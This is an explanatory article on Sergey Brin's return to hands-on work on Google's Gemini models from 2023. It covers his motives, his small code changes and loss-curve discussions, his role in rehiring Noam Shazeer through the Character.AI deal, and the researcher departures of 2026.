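# Sergey Brin's return to hands-on work at Google on Gemini, from 2023

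## When and why Brin came back

Sergey Brin and Larry Page founded Google in 1998, building on search research they did as doctoral students at Stanford. Brin gave up his last executive post at the end of 2019. By the summer of 2023 he was back at the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California, three or four days a week, sitting with the researchers building Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. He took no new title, and he told an audience that August that he drew no pay. As of December 2026, he still works on Gemini, and his only formal position is a seat on the board.

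### The 2019 exit

On December 3, 2019, Alphabet, the holding company that has owned Google since 2015, announced that Larry Page was stepping down as chief executive and Brin as president, effective immediately (Alphabet, 2019). Sundar Pichai, who already ran Google, took over Alphabet as well.

Page and Brin wrote in *A letter from Larry and Sergey* that they were stepping down because Alphabet and Google no longer needed two chief executives and a president. They compared themselves to proud parents who would offer "advice and love, but not daily nagging". They promised to stay on as board members and to keep talking with Pichai, especially about subjects they were passionate about, and Pichai told staff the same day that the founders would still be around to advise. Neither founder wrote of retiring, but Brin later used the word "retirement" when he began telling the story of his return.

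He also kept his super-voting shares, which carry ten votes each and give him and Page together a majority of the votes at Alphabet. That is enough to decide who sits on the board that Pichai answers to, so Brin did not need anyone to appoint him when he came back. He held no rank in the organisation of the researchers he joined in 2023, though he and Page ultimately controlled it.

### Gemini and the alarm over ChatGPT

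Gemini is a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model over many steps so that its predictions get better. A model that predicts text well enough can answer questions and write code. Google designed Gemini to handle images and other material as well as text.

Google had a long head start in this work. In 2011 it started a research unit, Google Brain, inside Google X, the experimental division that Brin led. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design used in today's large language models. By 2021 Google had a conversational model, LaMDA, which it announced but held back from general release.

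In November 2022, the research company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use. The next month, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In April 2023, Pichai merged Google Brain with DeepMind, a London laboratory that Alphabet owned but had let run independently. He put DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis in charge of the combined unit, Google DeepMind. Google announced Gemini the following month as its answer to OpenAI's GPT-4 and released the first version in December 2023.

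Brin and his colleagues often describe the goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, but they don't all define it the same way. Hassabis, speaking beside Brin in May 2025, reserved the term for a system that could match what the best human minds in history have done, consistently enough that a team of experts would need months to find an obvious flaw. Brin defines it as AI that can improve itself, according to the summary of a June 2026 talk in CEOInterviews.AI's *Sergey Brin* (2026).

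### Dating the return

Most of what outsiders know about the timing comes from one newspaper report. In *Sergey Brin Is Back in the Trenches at Google*, published in The Wall Street Journal in July 2023, Kruppa and Seetharaman reported that Brin had been coming to the Mountain View offices "in recent months generally three to four days a week". They wrote that he had joined meetings about AI there in late 2022 and that his involvement had since become more frequent and more intense. He was holding weekly discussions of new research, helping with hiring, and talking with the Gemini group about details such as the curves that track a model's error during training.

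The reporters relied on unnamed sources, described as "people familiar with the matter" and current and former employees. Google went on the record only to confirm that Brin had no formal new role, and a spokeswoman for Brin did not respond. The unnamed sources are fairly reliable on how often Brin came to the office, because he sat in Charleston East, a new building where Pichai also has an office, and people working nearby could have counted his visits. They are less reliable on his motives. The employees attributed his presence to a pivotal moment in AI and his long interest in the subject, but they were guessing at his reasons.

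Other evidence supports the dates. 9to5Google's *Sergey Brin taking more active AI role at Google* (2023), written on July 20, the day of the Journal's report, noted that news of both founders helping to plan the company's AI strategy had emerged at the start of that year. In March 2023 a photographer took a picture of Brin with Pichai at headquarters during a visit by the prime minister of Luxembourg. The founders also sat in on reviews of the AI products Google was preparing for its May developer conference.

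Brin's own account starts earlier, when the office was still closed. In a talk at Stanford in December 2025 (given in full in Stanford eCorner's *Sergey Brin (Google & Alphabet)*, 2025), he said that he had wanted to go back then. After "a number of months" some employees began going in, and he occasionally did too. He then spent more and more time on "what later became called Gemini".

Brin's dates are rough, but the order of events is clear enough to test. He told the Stanford audience that he had retired about a month before COVID hit, but his exit was announced more than three months before the Bay Area locked down in March 2020. Google reopened in stages, which is one reason accounts of the date differ. It let volunteers back into some American offices during 2021, and from April 2022 it required most Bay Area employees to come in about three days a week. Even the later date was more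 than seven months before ChatGPT's release, so if Brin began when he says he did, his first visits had nothing to do with the chatbot.

Most press accounts nonetheless begin with ChatGPT. In *Why Google's co-founder left retirement to work on AI* (The Verge, August 2023), Heath wrote that "everything changed" late in 2022, when Google had to respond to the chatbot. Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026) likewise describes Brin rallying staff after ChatGPT's launch jolted the company. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Google cofounder Sergey Brin said he was 'spiraling' before returning to work* (Fortune, December 2026) instead runs together the reopening of the offices and the work on Gemini, as though Brin started on the model as soon as he returned. At Stanford, however, he described moving gradually from one to the other.

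The two accounts are consistent if Brin returned gradually. Kruppa and Seetharaman called him "an occasional presence" at headquarters in the years before 2023, when most of his attention was on airships, disaster aid and giving away money. That matches his own memory of dropping in. The Journal's sources said he was there more often in the months after ChatGPT's release. Brin gave roughly the same date for his technical work, saying in May 2025 that he had started "sort of a couple years ago". He most likely made casual visits from 2021 or early 2022, joined AI meetings in late 2022, and was working close to a full week by mid-2023. It is unclear what he did on the earliest visits, which he mentions only briefly.

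### What Brin has said about his reasons

Brin first explained his return in public in August 2023, a few weeks after the Journal's report. He had taken the microphone to fill time for a late speaker at a hackathon in AGI House, a mansion in Hillsborough, south of San Francisco, where AI founders live and meet. Someone in the crowd of about 200 asked why he had gone back to Google. He said he had been "pretty much retired" since around the start of the pandemic, but had never known such a revolutionary time in computer science and "didn't want to miss out". Heath worked from an attendee's audio recording, so the wording is probably close to exact.

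At AGI House again in March 2024, Brin was asked whether he wanted to build AGI. He said yes, and added that he "kind of came out of retirement just because of the trajectory of AI". The quote comes from *Sergey Brin on Gemini 1.5 Pro (Goldfish)* (2024), a machine-made transcript with many errors. In one remark, the names of two chatbots appear as "Jiaqi, T, Rock". Fortune (2024) quoted that remark with the names as ChatGPT and Grok, and otherwise almost word for word, so the transcript seems reliable where its sentences make sense, as the one about retirement does. This is the only time Brin has given AI as the sole cause of his return, and his later talks do not support the word "just".

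In May 2025 Brin told a less flattering story onstage in Miami with the hosts of the All-In podcast (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025). He said he had meant to spend retirement reading physics books in cafés but saw within about a month that this was not going to happen, so he began going to the office once people could. Later, at a party, an OpenAI employee, "this guy named Dan", asked him what he was doing with himself during the greatest transformation computer science had ever seen. Brin said he was "already" going in a little by then, and he decided Dan was right.

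That same month he turned up unannounced at a session with Hassabis at I/O, Google's developer conference. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz, who was interviewing Hassabis, said AI had become a race and asked Brin whether that was why he had come back. According to The Singju Post, Brin replied, "I wouldn't say it's because of the race", but said in the same reply that Google fully intended Gemini to be the first AGI. He gave the science as his reason, saying that no computer scientist should be retired at such a moment. Kantrowitz (2025) put that line at the top of the published interview, *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics*.

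Brin discussed his retirement in the most detail at Stanford that December, after a student asked him what makes a good life. He called retiring "the worst decision". He said the café plan had failed because the pandemic had closed the cafés, and described himself as stewing at home, "spiraling, kind of not being sharp". Gemini gave him a technical and creative outlet, and he thought staying retired would have been a big mistake.

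Brin was back at AGI House in June 2026, where his host, Rocky Yu, said that many people credited Gemini's improvement to Brin's comeback. Brin called that "a little bit exaggerated" and credited a team that had reached critical mass. Asked about his own experience, he repeated his theme from 2023, that this was a unique time in history and in science, and asked who would not want to be "pushing the edges of intelligence".

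In 2023 and 2024 Brin talked only about the attraction of AI, and in 2025 he began to say that retirement had made him miserable. He may have embellished the story as he retold it, since he used the line about the cafés in both Miami and Stanford. But he was also answering different questions. A student asking about the good life will get a more personal answer than a hall full of startup founders, and I/O was his own company's showcase, where "we were losing" would have been an odd thing to volunteer. He had already told the 2023 hackathon that he spent his retirement studying quantum field theory, so at least that detail was not a later invention.

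### Curiosity, restlessness and competition

Brin was already excited about AI before he left, so excitement alone cannot explain why he took a desk in Charleston East when he did. In his 2018 letter to shareholders, which Kruppa and Seetharaman quote, he called the revival of AI "the most significant development in computing in my lifetime", but he still gave up his post a year later.

Of the reasons Brin has given, restlessness best explains his first visits. He was going in occasionally, with no project, before there was a public AI race to join. It is also an awkward thing for a billionaire to admit in front of students, which makes it slightly more credible. But a bored founder with his money could have gone back to airships or physics. The other two reasons are needed to explain why he settled on large language models and went from occasional visits to working there most of the week.

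Brin is harder to take at his word on competition. He told Kantrowitz that the race had not brought him back, but three months earlier he had written to Gemini staff that "the final race to AGI is afoot", in a memo that Fortune quoted. The two statements could both be true, since he may have returned for the science and then found that he badly wanted to win. Still, the memo makes it hard to treat the rivalry as incidental to his work. None of his explanations mentions his shareholding either, which the Journal valued at close to $90 billion in July 2023. He says he does not need the income, which is surely true, but an owner on that scale has reasons beyond income to care whether OpenAI overtakes Google.

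Brin gave his fullest account of what went wrong at Google in the same Stanford talk, when asked about the state of AI. "We for sure messed up," he said. He said Google "underinvested" after publishing the transformer paper, because it didn't take the work as seriously as it should have and didn't put enough computing power behind it. It was also "too scared" to put chatbots in front of the public, because chatbots say dumb things. OpenAI "ran with it", which he called a super smart insight.

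Brin was partly responsible for the early underinvestment, since he was president of Alphabet when the paper came out and for more than two years afterwards. He had been slow to see the value of neural networks before. At the World Economic Forum in 2017, he said of Google Brain's early work, which was done in his own division, that he "didn't pay attention to it at all". But he had left by the time Google decided to hold LaMDA back.

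Brin has not said that he came back to repair the mistake. He admitted it and told the story of his retirement in answers to separate questions. He made the admission late in 2025, when Google was regaining ground and it was easier to be candid, and he also mentioned Google's advantages, including its own AI chips, its data centres and its long record of research. The admission does show that he saw ChatGPT as the success of an idea that Google already had but was too timid to release. That would be a strong reason to take up hands-on work for someone who already thought AI the most important development of his lifetime and was already wandering the half-empty offices.

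The three motives look more like successive stages than rival explanations, though the second and third are hard to separate. For example, Brin tells the story of meeting Dan as one about curiosity, in which a computer scientist is reminded of what he was missing, but Dan worked for the competitor. Brin also didn't say when the party where they met took place. If it was before November 2022, he had decided to take AI seriously again before ChatGPT embarrassed Google, and the press has the cause wrong. If it was later, Dan was telling him what the whole industry had just found out, and the press account is nearly right.

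## His part in code and model training

On January 24, 2023, about eight weeks after ChatGPT came out, Brin filed a request for access to the data that Google used to train LaMDA, the conversational model it had before Gemini. Forbes reported the request within three weeks. Slashdot's *Back At Google Again, Cofounder Sergey Brin Just Filed His First Code*, which quotes the Forbes article, describes a two-line change to a configuration file that added his username. Several dozen engineers approved the change.

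### The LaMDA changelist

Google's engineers change its shared code through changelists, or CLs. An engineer edits a private copy of the files and uploads the differences with a short description. Colleagues read the changes line by line, ask for corrections, and reply "LGTM" ("looks good to me") once satisfied. The engineer can then submit the changelist, which adds the changes to the shared code. One approval is normally enough if it comes from someone responsible for those files.

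Changes to permissions can go through the same process as changes to code. A configuration file holds settings that a program reads when it runs, and these often include a list of the people who may open something. Adding a name to that list takes a changelist, just as rewriting part of the model would, so newspapers could fairly call Brin's edit a code request. But the edit involved almost no programming and did not change LaMDA's behaviour. It suggests that he wanted to look at the model's underlying data and not just a demonstration, though what he did with the data is unknown.

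Forbes relied on unnamed people, but they were good sources for a claim this narrow, because anyone who can open a changelist can count its lines. Two of them connected the request with LaMDA, and a person who had seen it provided the details. Business Insider's *Sergey Brin appears to make first request in years to access Google* (2023) adds that Forbes had seen screenshots.

The dozens of approvals reflect Brin's fame more than his code. Some came from engineers outside the team, and the person who saw the request thought they just wanted to be able to say they had approved the co-founder's work. A Slashdot commenter who claimed to have worked at Google for eleven years wrote that employees there do this with any controversial or very popular code change. Some employees were less pleased. Google had decided that month to lay off 6% of its workforce, and one employee commented, "Fix Google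 First".

Brin later broadly confirmed this. In May 2025, the hosts of the All-In podcast told him that his return to submitting code had "freaked everybody out". According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Sergey Brin's Interview at All-In Live from Miami* (2025), he replied that the code "wasn't very exciting". He thought he had needed to add himself to get access to some things, and he had submitted "a minor CL here or there", which people have to do to run basic experiments. So he made a few small changes beyond the one Forbes found, but he didn't say what they were.

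### Loss curves and weekly research discussions

By the summer of 2023, Brin was discussing loss curves with the Gemini researchers, according to Kruppa and Seetharaman's unnamed sources. Their article describes a loss curve as a way of measuring a program's performance over time, which is correct if "time" means progress through a single training run.

A language model reads a passage and gives every possible next word a probability. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of them.) The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability *p* that it gave to the correct word:

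loss = −ln(*p*)

Suppose the passage is "She poured the tea into a" and the next word is "cup". If the model gives "cup" a probability of 0.25, its loss on that word is 1.39. If more training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. A probability of 1 would give a loss of zero, while a probability of 0.01 would give a loss of 4.61, so the loss is large when the model gives the right word a very low probability. Training aims to lower the average loss over many words. An average of 1.39 means that the model's uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among four equally likely words.

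The curve plots this average against the amount of training so far. It usually drops steeply and then flattens, and researchers use it to make several kinds of decision:

- A sudden spike may mean bad data or unstable settings. The team can go back to a saved copy of the model, change something and restart.
- If the loss keeps falling on the training text but stops falling on text the model has never seen, the model is starting to memorise, and more of the same training will not help much.
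- Researchers can train two designs on the same data and keep the one with the lower curve.
- Curves from several small models help them estimate how a much larger one will turn out, before they commit a great deal of computing power to it.

Brin described a case of the last kind at AGI House in March 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the team called Goldfish, began as part of a "scaling ladder experiment", according to the machine-made transcript in *Sergey Brin on Gemini 1.5 Pro (Goldfish)*. In a scaling ladder, researchers train increasingly large models to see how results change with size. The model was much more capable than they expected, and Google decided to let people try it without waiting. Brin said "we" throughout and did not claim the decision as his own.

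Loss measures only how well a model predicts text. A model with low loss can still ignore instructions or give useless answers, so developers also try out checkpoints, the copies they save partway through a training run. Brin talked about judging a model's progress from its checkpoints in another May 2025 interview, according to the summary in BriefRead's *Sergey Brin on the Future of AI & Gemini*.

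The Journal's sources said that Brin discussed loss curves with researchers, which does not establish that he decided how to respond to them. Learning to read a loss curve takes a few minutes, but judging whether a bump in one matters requires experience with earlier runs, which Brin was only beginning to get in 2023.

In 2023 he also held weekly discussions with Google employees about new AI research. Regular meetings give someone without formal rank a way to influence what colleagues pay attention to, but it is unclear whether these changed anything in Gemini. In December 2025 he told an audience at Stanford that he still kept up periodically with research from Stanford and other universities, according to Stanford eCorner.

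### Accounts of his hands-on work

Two Google executives have since said publicly that Brin was coding. In May 2025, Pichai told David Friedberg, one of the All-In hosts, that Brin was involved with Gemini "in a pretty hardcore way" and sat coding among its engineers. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he added that Brin looked at loss curves and gave feedback on model architectures (the internal design of the networks) and on how to improve post-training. In February 2026, Hassabis told Fortune that "Sergey has been in the weeds, programming," and that Page was involved in more strategic ways (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*).

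Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and Pichai has an office in Brin's building, so both were well placed to know about his work. But Brin is one of the company's two controlling shareholders, and neither man could easily say anything unflattering about him. Pichai also emphasized how a founder's presence helps morale, which he could judge without reading any of Brin's code.

Brin's own account is more modest. Someone at AGI House in March 2024 asked whether he was personally writing code, and three sources give different versions of his answer. Ben's Bites' *Google's Co-founder answers questions about Gemini and AGI*, a cleaned-up transcript, has "I haven't actually written code recently". The machine transcript has him "not actually writing code". But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement' to work on AI*, reported that he had been writing some. All three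 include his remark that nobody would be impressed by the code, which would make little sense if he had written none. According to both transcripts, he did a little debugging now and then, looked into how a model worked or analysed its performance in a different way, and sometimes had AI write code for him because he was "rusty".

That last detail may explain part of the gap between Brin's description and Hassabis's. Two years later, AI tools could do far more of the work, and "programming" had come to include directing them. Brin may also have been doing more by then, or Hassabis may have been generous.

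In May 2025 Brin told the All-In hosts which parts of Gemini he had worked on. He said that about a year earlier he had been very close to pre-training, the main stage, in which a model learns to predict text using enormous computing power. He had learned a lot from it and run "little baby experiments", mostly for fun and "so I could say I did it". More recently he had moved towards post-training, in which developers then teach the model to follow instructions, use tools and reason at length before it answers. At Google I/O that week he said he spent most of his time with the people working on Gemini's text models and only occasionally looked into images and video, according to The Singju Post. According to BriefRead's summary, he preferred text because he thought the core text model mattered most for coding, and so for getting AI to help improve AI.

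In these interviews, neither Brin nor Pichai nor Hassabis names a feature of Gemini that Brin built, an experiment of his that affected a released model, or a training decision he made. The most specific change Brin claims is to an office rule. He told the All-In hosts that an internal web page listed which tools employees could use for coding, and that Gemini was on the forbidden list, for reasons that "boggled" his mind. He said nobody would have enforced the rule, but he had "a big fight" over it and took it to his boss, who was supportive. It still took him "a shocking period of time" to clear up. The story suggests he worked through Google's bureaucracy at least some of the time, when he could perhaps have given an order.

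Another of his stories sounds more like management than research. He used an AI tool to summarise one of the Gemini team's chat groups and assign everyone tasks, then pasted the result into the chat. He admitted fairly soon that the AI had written it. He also asked the tool who deserved promotion, and it picked a quiet young engineer he hadn't noticed. Her manager agreed, and Brin believed that she got the promotion. In the same interview he said he had no "real executive responsibilities", which was true of his title, but few other researchers could assign tasks to the whole group as an experiment.

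### His views on how models fail and improve

Brin's technical remarks are better evidence of what he understands than of what he has built. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's image generator after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, including racially diverse Nazis. At AGI House on March 2, in his first technical remarks to draw wide attention, Brin said that Google had "definitely messed up" and blamed the failure mostly on a lack of thorough testing.

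Inadequate testing explains how the fault reached the public, but not what caused it. Google's technical report on the first models, *Gemini* (2023, later expanded), gives some support to Brin's explanation. It describes outside groups checking the model for neutrality and for harm in how it represented people, and 120 selected users trying Gemini Advanced, the paid chatbot. The focus areas it names for the user programme include safety, coding and factual accuracy, but not image generation.

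Brin said that, separately from the problem with the pictures, Gemini's text models leaned left "in many cases". Google hadn't intended this and hadn't fully worked out why it happened, he said. He said the latest version should be at least 80% better on the test cases Google had covered, and that any company's model would give odd answers if people pushed it hard enough. His use of a figure suggests that he was following the repair closely, but he didn't claim to have worked on it. He was also there to invite people to try Gemini 1.5 Pro, which he said Google had not yet thoroughly tested for political leanings either.

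Brin thinks progress depends more on better algorithms than on added computing power. In May 2025, on stage with Hassabis, he guessed that this would be true in the future. In December he went further, telling a Stanford student that algorithmic progress had already outpaced scaling "over the last decade or something". He said data centres get the attention because people can see companies building them, but described extra computing power as "dessert" after the main course and vegetables of algorithmic work.

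His evidence was an analogy with the N-body problem, which involves simulating many objects that pull on one another by gravity. The obvious method calculates the force between every pair, so a million stars need about 500 billion calculations for each step of the simulation. Methods from the 1980s treat a distant cluster as a single object, so the number of calculations grows roughly as *N* log *N*. For the same stars, that is about 20 million calculations, or some 25,000 times fewer, before allowing for the extra work of grouping the stars. Brin remembered seeing a plot in graduate school that showed gains like this far outpacing the improvement in computers since the 1950s.

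The contributions of algorithms and computing power are harder to compare for language models. Even in the N-body problem, the saving grows with the number of stars, so which contributes more depends on the size of the problem. With language models, some algorithms help only when a company has the computing power to use them at scale, which makes the two contributions hard to separate. Brin gave no figures for language models. In the same talk he also regretted that Google had not put enough computing power behind the transformer, which is odd if computing power is secondary. The two remarks are compatible if algorithms account for most of the gains but still need enough hardware to produce them. Brin also said at I/O that algorithms are the part of the work that interests him most, so he may be inclined to rate them highly.

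By June 2026 he was most excited about specialised models merging into general ones. At AGI House, he said Google used to need a separate model for each kind of scientific problem and still did for protein folding, but its main Gemini models could now be the best available in fields such as mathematics. He linked this to transfer, in which training on one kind of task improves performance on another. His examples in the transcript in *Sergey Brin* are coding practice that helps with mathematical reasoning, and image training that might help a model think through geometry problems written in words. He said he would not have predicted the convergence at the outset.

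A year earlier, he had told the All-In hosts that a specialised model was still a good way to experiment, because researchers could pursue one target without handling every language, image and sound at once. They could then build what they learned into the general model. He said specialised models might stay a little smaller, faster and cheaper, but the trend was towards general models.

He has also become more confident in the transformer. In March 2024 he said he would hedge his bets and try other designs too. Asked in June 2026 whether transformers could be enough for AGI, he guessed that "something close to that" could, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Sergey Brin Sees A Path To AGI But Not Beyond It*. He noted that the design had already changed a lot since the 2017 paper, for instance with sparse versions that use only part of the network for each piece of text. He also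 said the audience had probably spent more time than he had with Omni, Google's new video-generating model, because he was "deep into self-improvement game".

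## Recruiting researchers and keeping them

In July 2023, early in Brin's return, Kruppa and Seetharaman reported that he had "intervened in personnel matters", including the hiring of sought-after researchers. They cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. "Intervened" could mean anything from making a friendly phone call to overriding a pay limit. The claim is plausible because recruiters and hiring managers would have known when he stepped in, but they would have found it harder to tell whether a candidate accepted because of him.

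### What a founder can offer

At a company as large as Google, a manager trying to recruit a famous researcher has to keep the pay within the range for the job or get an exception approved by someone higher up, and someone else decides who gets computing power. Brin has no formal authority over pay or computing power either. But he is a controlling shareholder, so when he tells an executive that an offer should be larger or should go out this week, the executive has good reason to try to make it happen.

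Brin has used that kind of influence elsewhere in the company. A person who knew about his efforts told Reuters in 2026 that he relied on his implicit power as a co-founder to steer resources towards the work he favoured. He usually went through Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive. Woo's *How Google's New AI Architect Plans to Spread Gemini Everywhere* described Kavukcuoglu as the company's AI "fixer", the person Brin turned to when he needed something done in the AI unit, such as allocating chips.

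Chips matter in recruiting because researchers can't test ambitious ideas without them. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, once tried to hire a senior researcher from Meta and was told to come back when he had 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Business Insider's *Sergey Brin personally called a Google employee* (2024) reports this story, but is mainly about Brin's more direct method of calling an employee himself.

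According to that article, a Google employee was planning to leave for OpenAI when Brin called. The call, together with "other promises and additional compensation", persuaded the employee to stay. The story first appeared in The Information, a technology news site, whose source was a "longtime AI researcher" and a friend of the employee. The source probably heard about the call from the employee. Neither Brin nor Google immediately responded to Business Insider.

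The call also came with more money, so it is impossible to say how much difference Brin himself made. He may have helped mainly by making Google's promises more credible. An employee with a rival offer has to decide whether to believe a manager's promises about future projects or pay, and a promise from a controlling shareholder is easier to believe. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, was also reportedly sending personal emails to DeepMind researchers at about the same time, and Meta was offering some candidates jobs without interviews.

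### Noam Shazeer's departure and return

Noam Shazeer, Brin's best-known recruit, had already worked at Google for many years. He co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, with seven others. According to its note on contributions, he proposed the paper's version of attention, the calculation a transformer uses to score how relevant each word in a passage is to the others. He also led earlier work on sparse networks, an approach Google used in Gemini 1.5 before he returned.

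Shazeer and his colleague Daniel de Freitas helped build LaMDA, and Shazeer quit in 2021 because Google would not release it. Kahn (2026) adds in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* that Shazeer is thought to have written an anonymous memo, later leaked, that criticised Google as too bureaucratic and risk-averse to beat smaller rivals in AI.

He and de Freitas then founded Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters and imitations of celebrities. It became popular but struggled as a business. NDTV's *Google Paid $2.7 Billion To Rehire AI Genius To Co-Lead Gemini* reports that Google held talks in 2023 about investing hundreds of millions of dollars in the company. In August 2024 the two companies instead agreed on a deal that brought Shazeer back to Google.

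The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that Brin had played a key role in bringing Shazeer back, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*. This could mean that Brin persuaded Shazeer, persuaded Google's management to pay, or both, and he was well placed to do either. Shazeer had left because Google would not release his chatbot. Few people at Google could concede that complaint with as much authority as Brin, who had recently told a conference that the company had been too timid about releasing AI applications.

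Shazeer had reasons to return to Google besides Brin's involvement. Google had been releasing chatbots for more than a year by then, so he did not have to take Brin's word that the policy had changed. His company was in difficulty, and he stood to make a great deal of money. Brin's involvement may have helped him decide or sped up the deal, but Google might have got him back without it.

### What the $2.7 billion paid for

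People with knowledge of the deal told the Journal that Google had paid around $2.7 billion, and that Shazeer had agreed to work for Google again as part of it. Officially, the payment was for a licence to use Character.AI's technology. Many people inside Google saw Shazeer's return as the main reason for it, according to the Journal's article as quoted by OODA Loop and Futurism.

The licence alone would have been a strange purchase at that price, because it was non-exclusive and Google already had Gemini. According to Quartz, investors had put some $150 million into Character.AI and had most recently valued it at roughly $1 billion. Google paid more than two and a half times that valuation without acquiring the company, which carried on under other management.

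Most of the money went to Character.AI's shareholders. The New York Times reported in August 2024 that about $2.5 billion would be used to buy them out. Investors were paid for their shares much as they would have been in a takeover, so they had little reason to object when the founders left. Shazeer, a large shareholder himself, made hundreds of millions of dollars by selling his stake rather than through a salary.

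In return, Google got the right to use the technology, and Shazeer, de Freitas and part of their research team came to work for Google. People in the industry call this an "acqui-hire", a deal in which a company pays for a start-up mainly to get its staff. Licensing the technology instead of buying the company can spare the buyer some of the regulatory review that a takeover may involve.

Google hired several people, and most of the $2.7 billion went to shareholders other than Shazeer, so the headlines about $2.7 billion for one man were misleading. The price was still extraordinary. Futurism quotes Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, as telling the Journal that Shazeer was "clearly a great person in that space" but asking whether he was "20 times as good as other people".

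Alphabet spent about $52.5 billion on capital investment in 2024, mostly on servers and data centres. A research idea that let all that equipment do 5% more work would have been worth roughly $2.6 billion that year. Real savings would be smaller, because much of the equipment does other jobs. Still, the calculation shows why a company might pay a great deal for someone with a record of such ideas, especially if its co-founder, like Brin, thinks algorithms matter more than computing power. It doesn't show that Shazeer produced such an idea after he returned.

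### Shazeer's second exit

Shazeer came back as a vice president of engineering and became one of Gemini's technical leaders, alongside Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals. Gemini improved a great deal while he was there, and in November 2025 Gemini 3 briefly overtook its competitors. His colleagues also worked on it, so it is hard to say how much of the progress was due to him.

On June 18, 2026, less than two years after the deal, Shazeer announced that he was joining OpenAI. His post, which appears in Neowin's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* (2026), called it "a difficult decision to move on" and said he was proud of the team at Google, but gave no reason for leaving. Kahn presumed that any period Shazeer had to stay to collect his full payment had ended.

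Brin helped recruit Shazeer, but this evidently did not keep him at Google for long. A founder can remove obstacles to an unusual hire, but this helps most at the time of hiring, because afterwards the recruit works in the same organisation as everyone else. Current and former employees told Kahn that Google DeepMind was still bureaucratic and highly averse to risk, the same faults Shazeer had complained about before. It is not known whether they were also why he left the second time.

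### Spotting and rewarding staff

Brin has also taken an interest in people who were already at Google and had not threatened to leave. For example, he said on All-In that an AI tool had picked out a quiet young engineer for promotion. When he went to her manager, the manager said she had been working hard, according to the Chinese-language transcript published by Roger's Note.

Brin told the story to support his view that management is the easiest thing for AI to do, but it is weak evidence for that. The manager apparently already knew about the engineer's work, so the tool's finding was new mainly to Brin. Brin also described one successful suggestion without saying how often the tool had been wrong. And a manager may find it hard to disagree when a controlling shareholder suggests that someone deserves promotion, though this one did at least give a reason.

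The story shows how a founder can affect the careers of people well below Noam Shazeer's level. People outside her team can easily overlook an engineer who is quiet in meetings and chats, and a word from Brin could change that. But he can't follow the work of thousands of employees, so this depends on whom he happens to notice.

Google's broader efforts to keep researchers relied on pay. It gave some of them special stock awards that vested faster than usual, Kahn reported, to stop rivals such as Meta from luring them away. Stock vests when the employee gains full ownership of it, usually in instalments over several years. Anyone who leaves early gives up any unvested stock. Faster vesting makes an award more attractive, but it also shortens the time during which the award gives the employee a reason to stay.

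In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) cites an engineer at Google DeepMind who described large retention and equity bonuses for some staff, and an earlier round of extra pay when Meta was making aggressive offers. It is unclear whether Brin had any part in these schemes, which were a more systematic response than telephoning people one at a time.

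### The departures of 2026

Days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Jumper had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Two other AlphaFold veterans, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also went to Anthropic. David Silver, one of DeepMind's earliest employees, had already left to found his own company, and in August Dean and Vinyals left to start another company.

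Alphabet's shares fell more than 5% on the Monday after the Shazeer and Jumper news. Kahn attributed the drop to the departures, although markets were falling worldwide around the same time.

Three current employees and one former employee of Google DeepMind spoke to Nolan for an article published that August. They said that well-funded rivals were recruiting aggressively, people were frustrated at being behind, and engineers wanted shares in AI companies that were about to hold an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. "There's a lot of just hopping over to pre-IPO labs," one said. Burnout was another complaint. These employees knew what colleagues were discussing and which offers were circulating, but they were guessing at why any particular person had left.

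Shares in a company preparing to go public are attractive because employees often can't sell private stock freely, and an IPO lets them turn it into cash, sometimes at a much higher price than when they received it. OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing at an estimated value of between $852 billion and $1 trillion, and Anthropic had filed at a reported $965 billion, according to International Business Times UK's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?* (2026). At those prices, someone who joined in June had already missed most of the growth, but a large grant could still be worth a great deal. Brin could support a bigger award of Alphabet stock, but he couldn't offer the prospect of an IPO, because Alphabet has been public since Google's IPO in 2004.

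Kahn doubted that money explained the two most famous exits. Shazeer was already very rich, and Jumper, whom Kahn had interviewed many times, did not seem to be driven mainly by pay. Jumper gave no public reason for leaving, but Kahn guessed that he saw a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic, which was planning more work in biology while science seemed to be becoming less of a priority at Google DeepMind.

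If it is right, Brin's efforts on Gemini would have done little to keep him, and may even have made him more likely to leave. Reuters reported that Brin had spent recent months urging key AI staff to commit fully to Gemini. That message would appeal less to a scientist who wants to work on proteins than to someone who wants to build the best general model.

Distance from Mountain View also mattered. By September 2026 Brin was working there in a converted snack area in Google's Gradient Canopy building, with Kavukcuoglu and other important members of the Gemini team at desks around him. *Fundador do Google retorna à empresa para tentar "salvar" o Gemini* (Fischer, 2026) takes this from a Business Insider report based on eight current and former employees. People at those desks could bring Brin a problem before they started looking for another job. Jumper, Adler and Pritzel had worked in London,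 where staff told Nolan of a steady "background pressure" as work moved to California.

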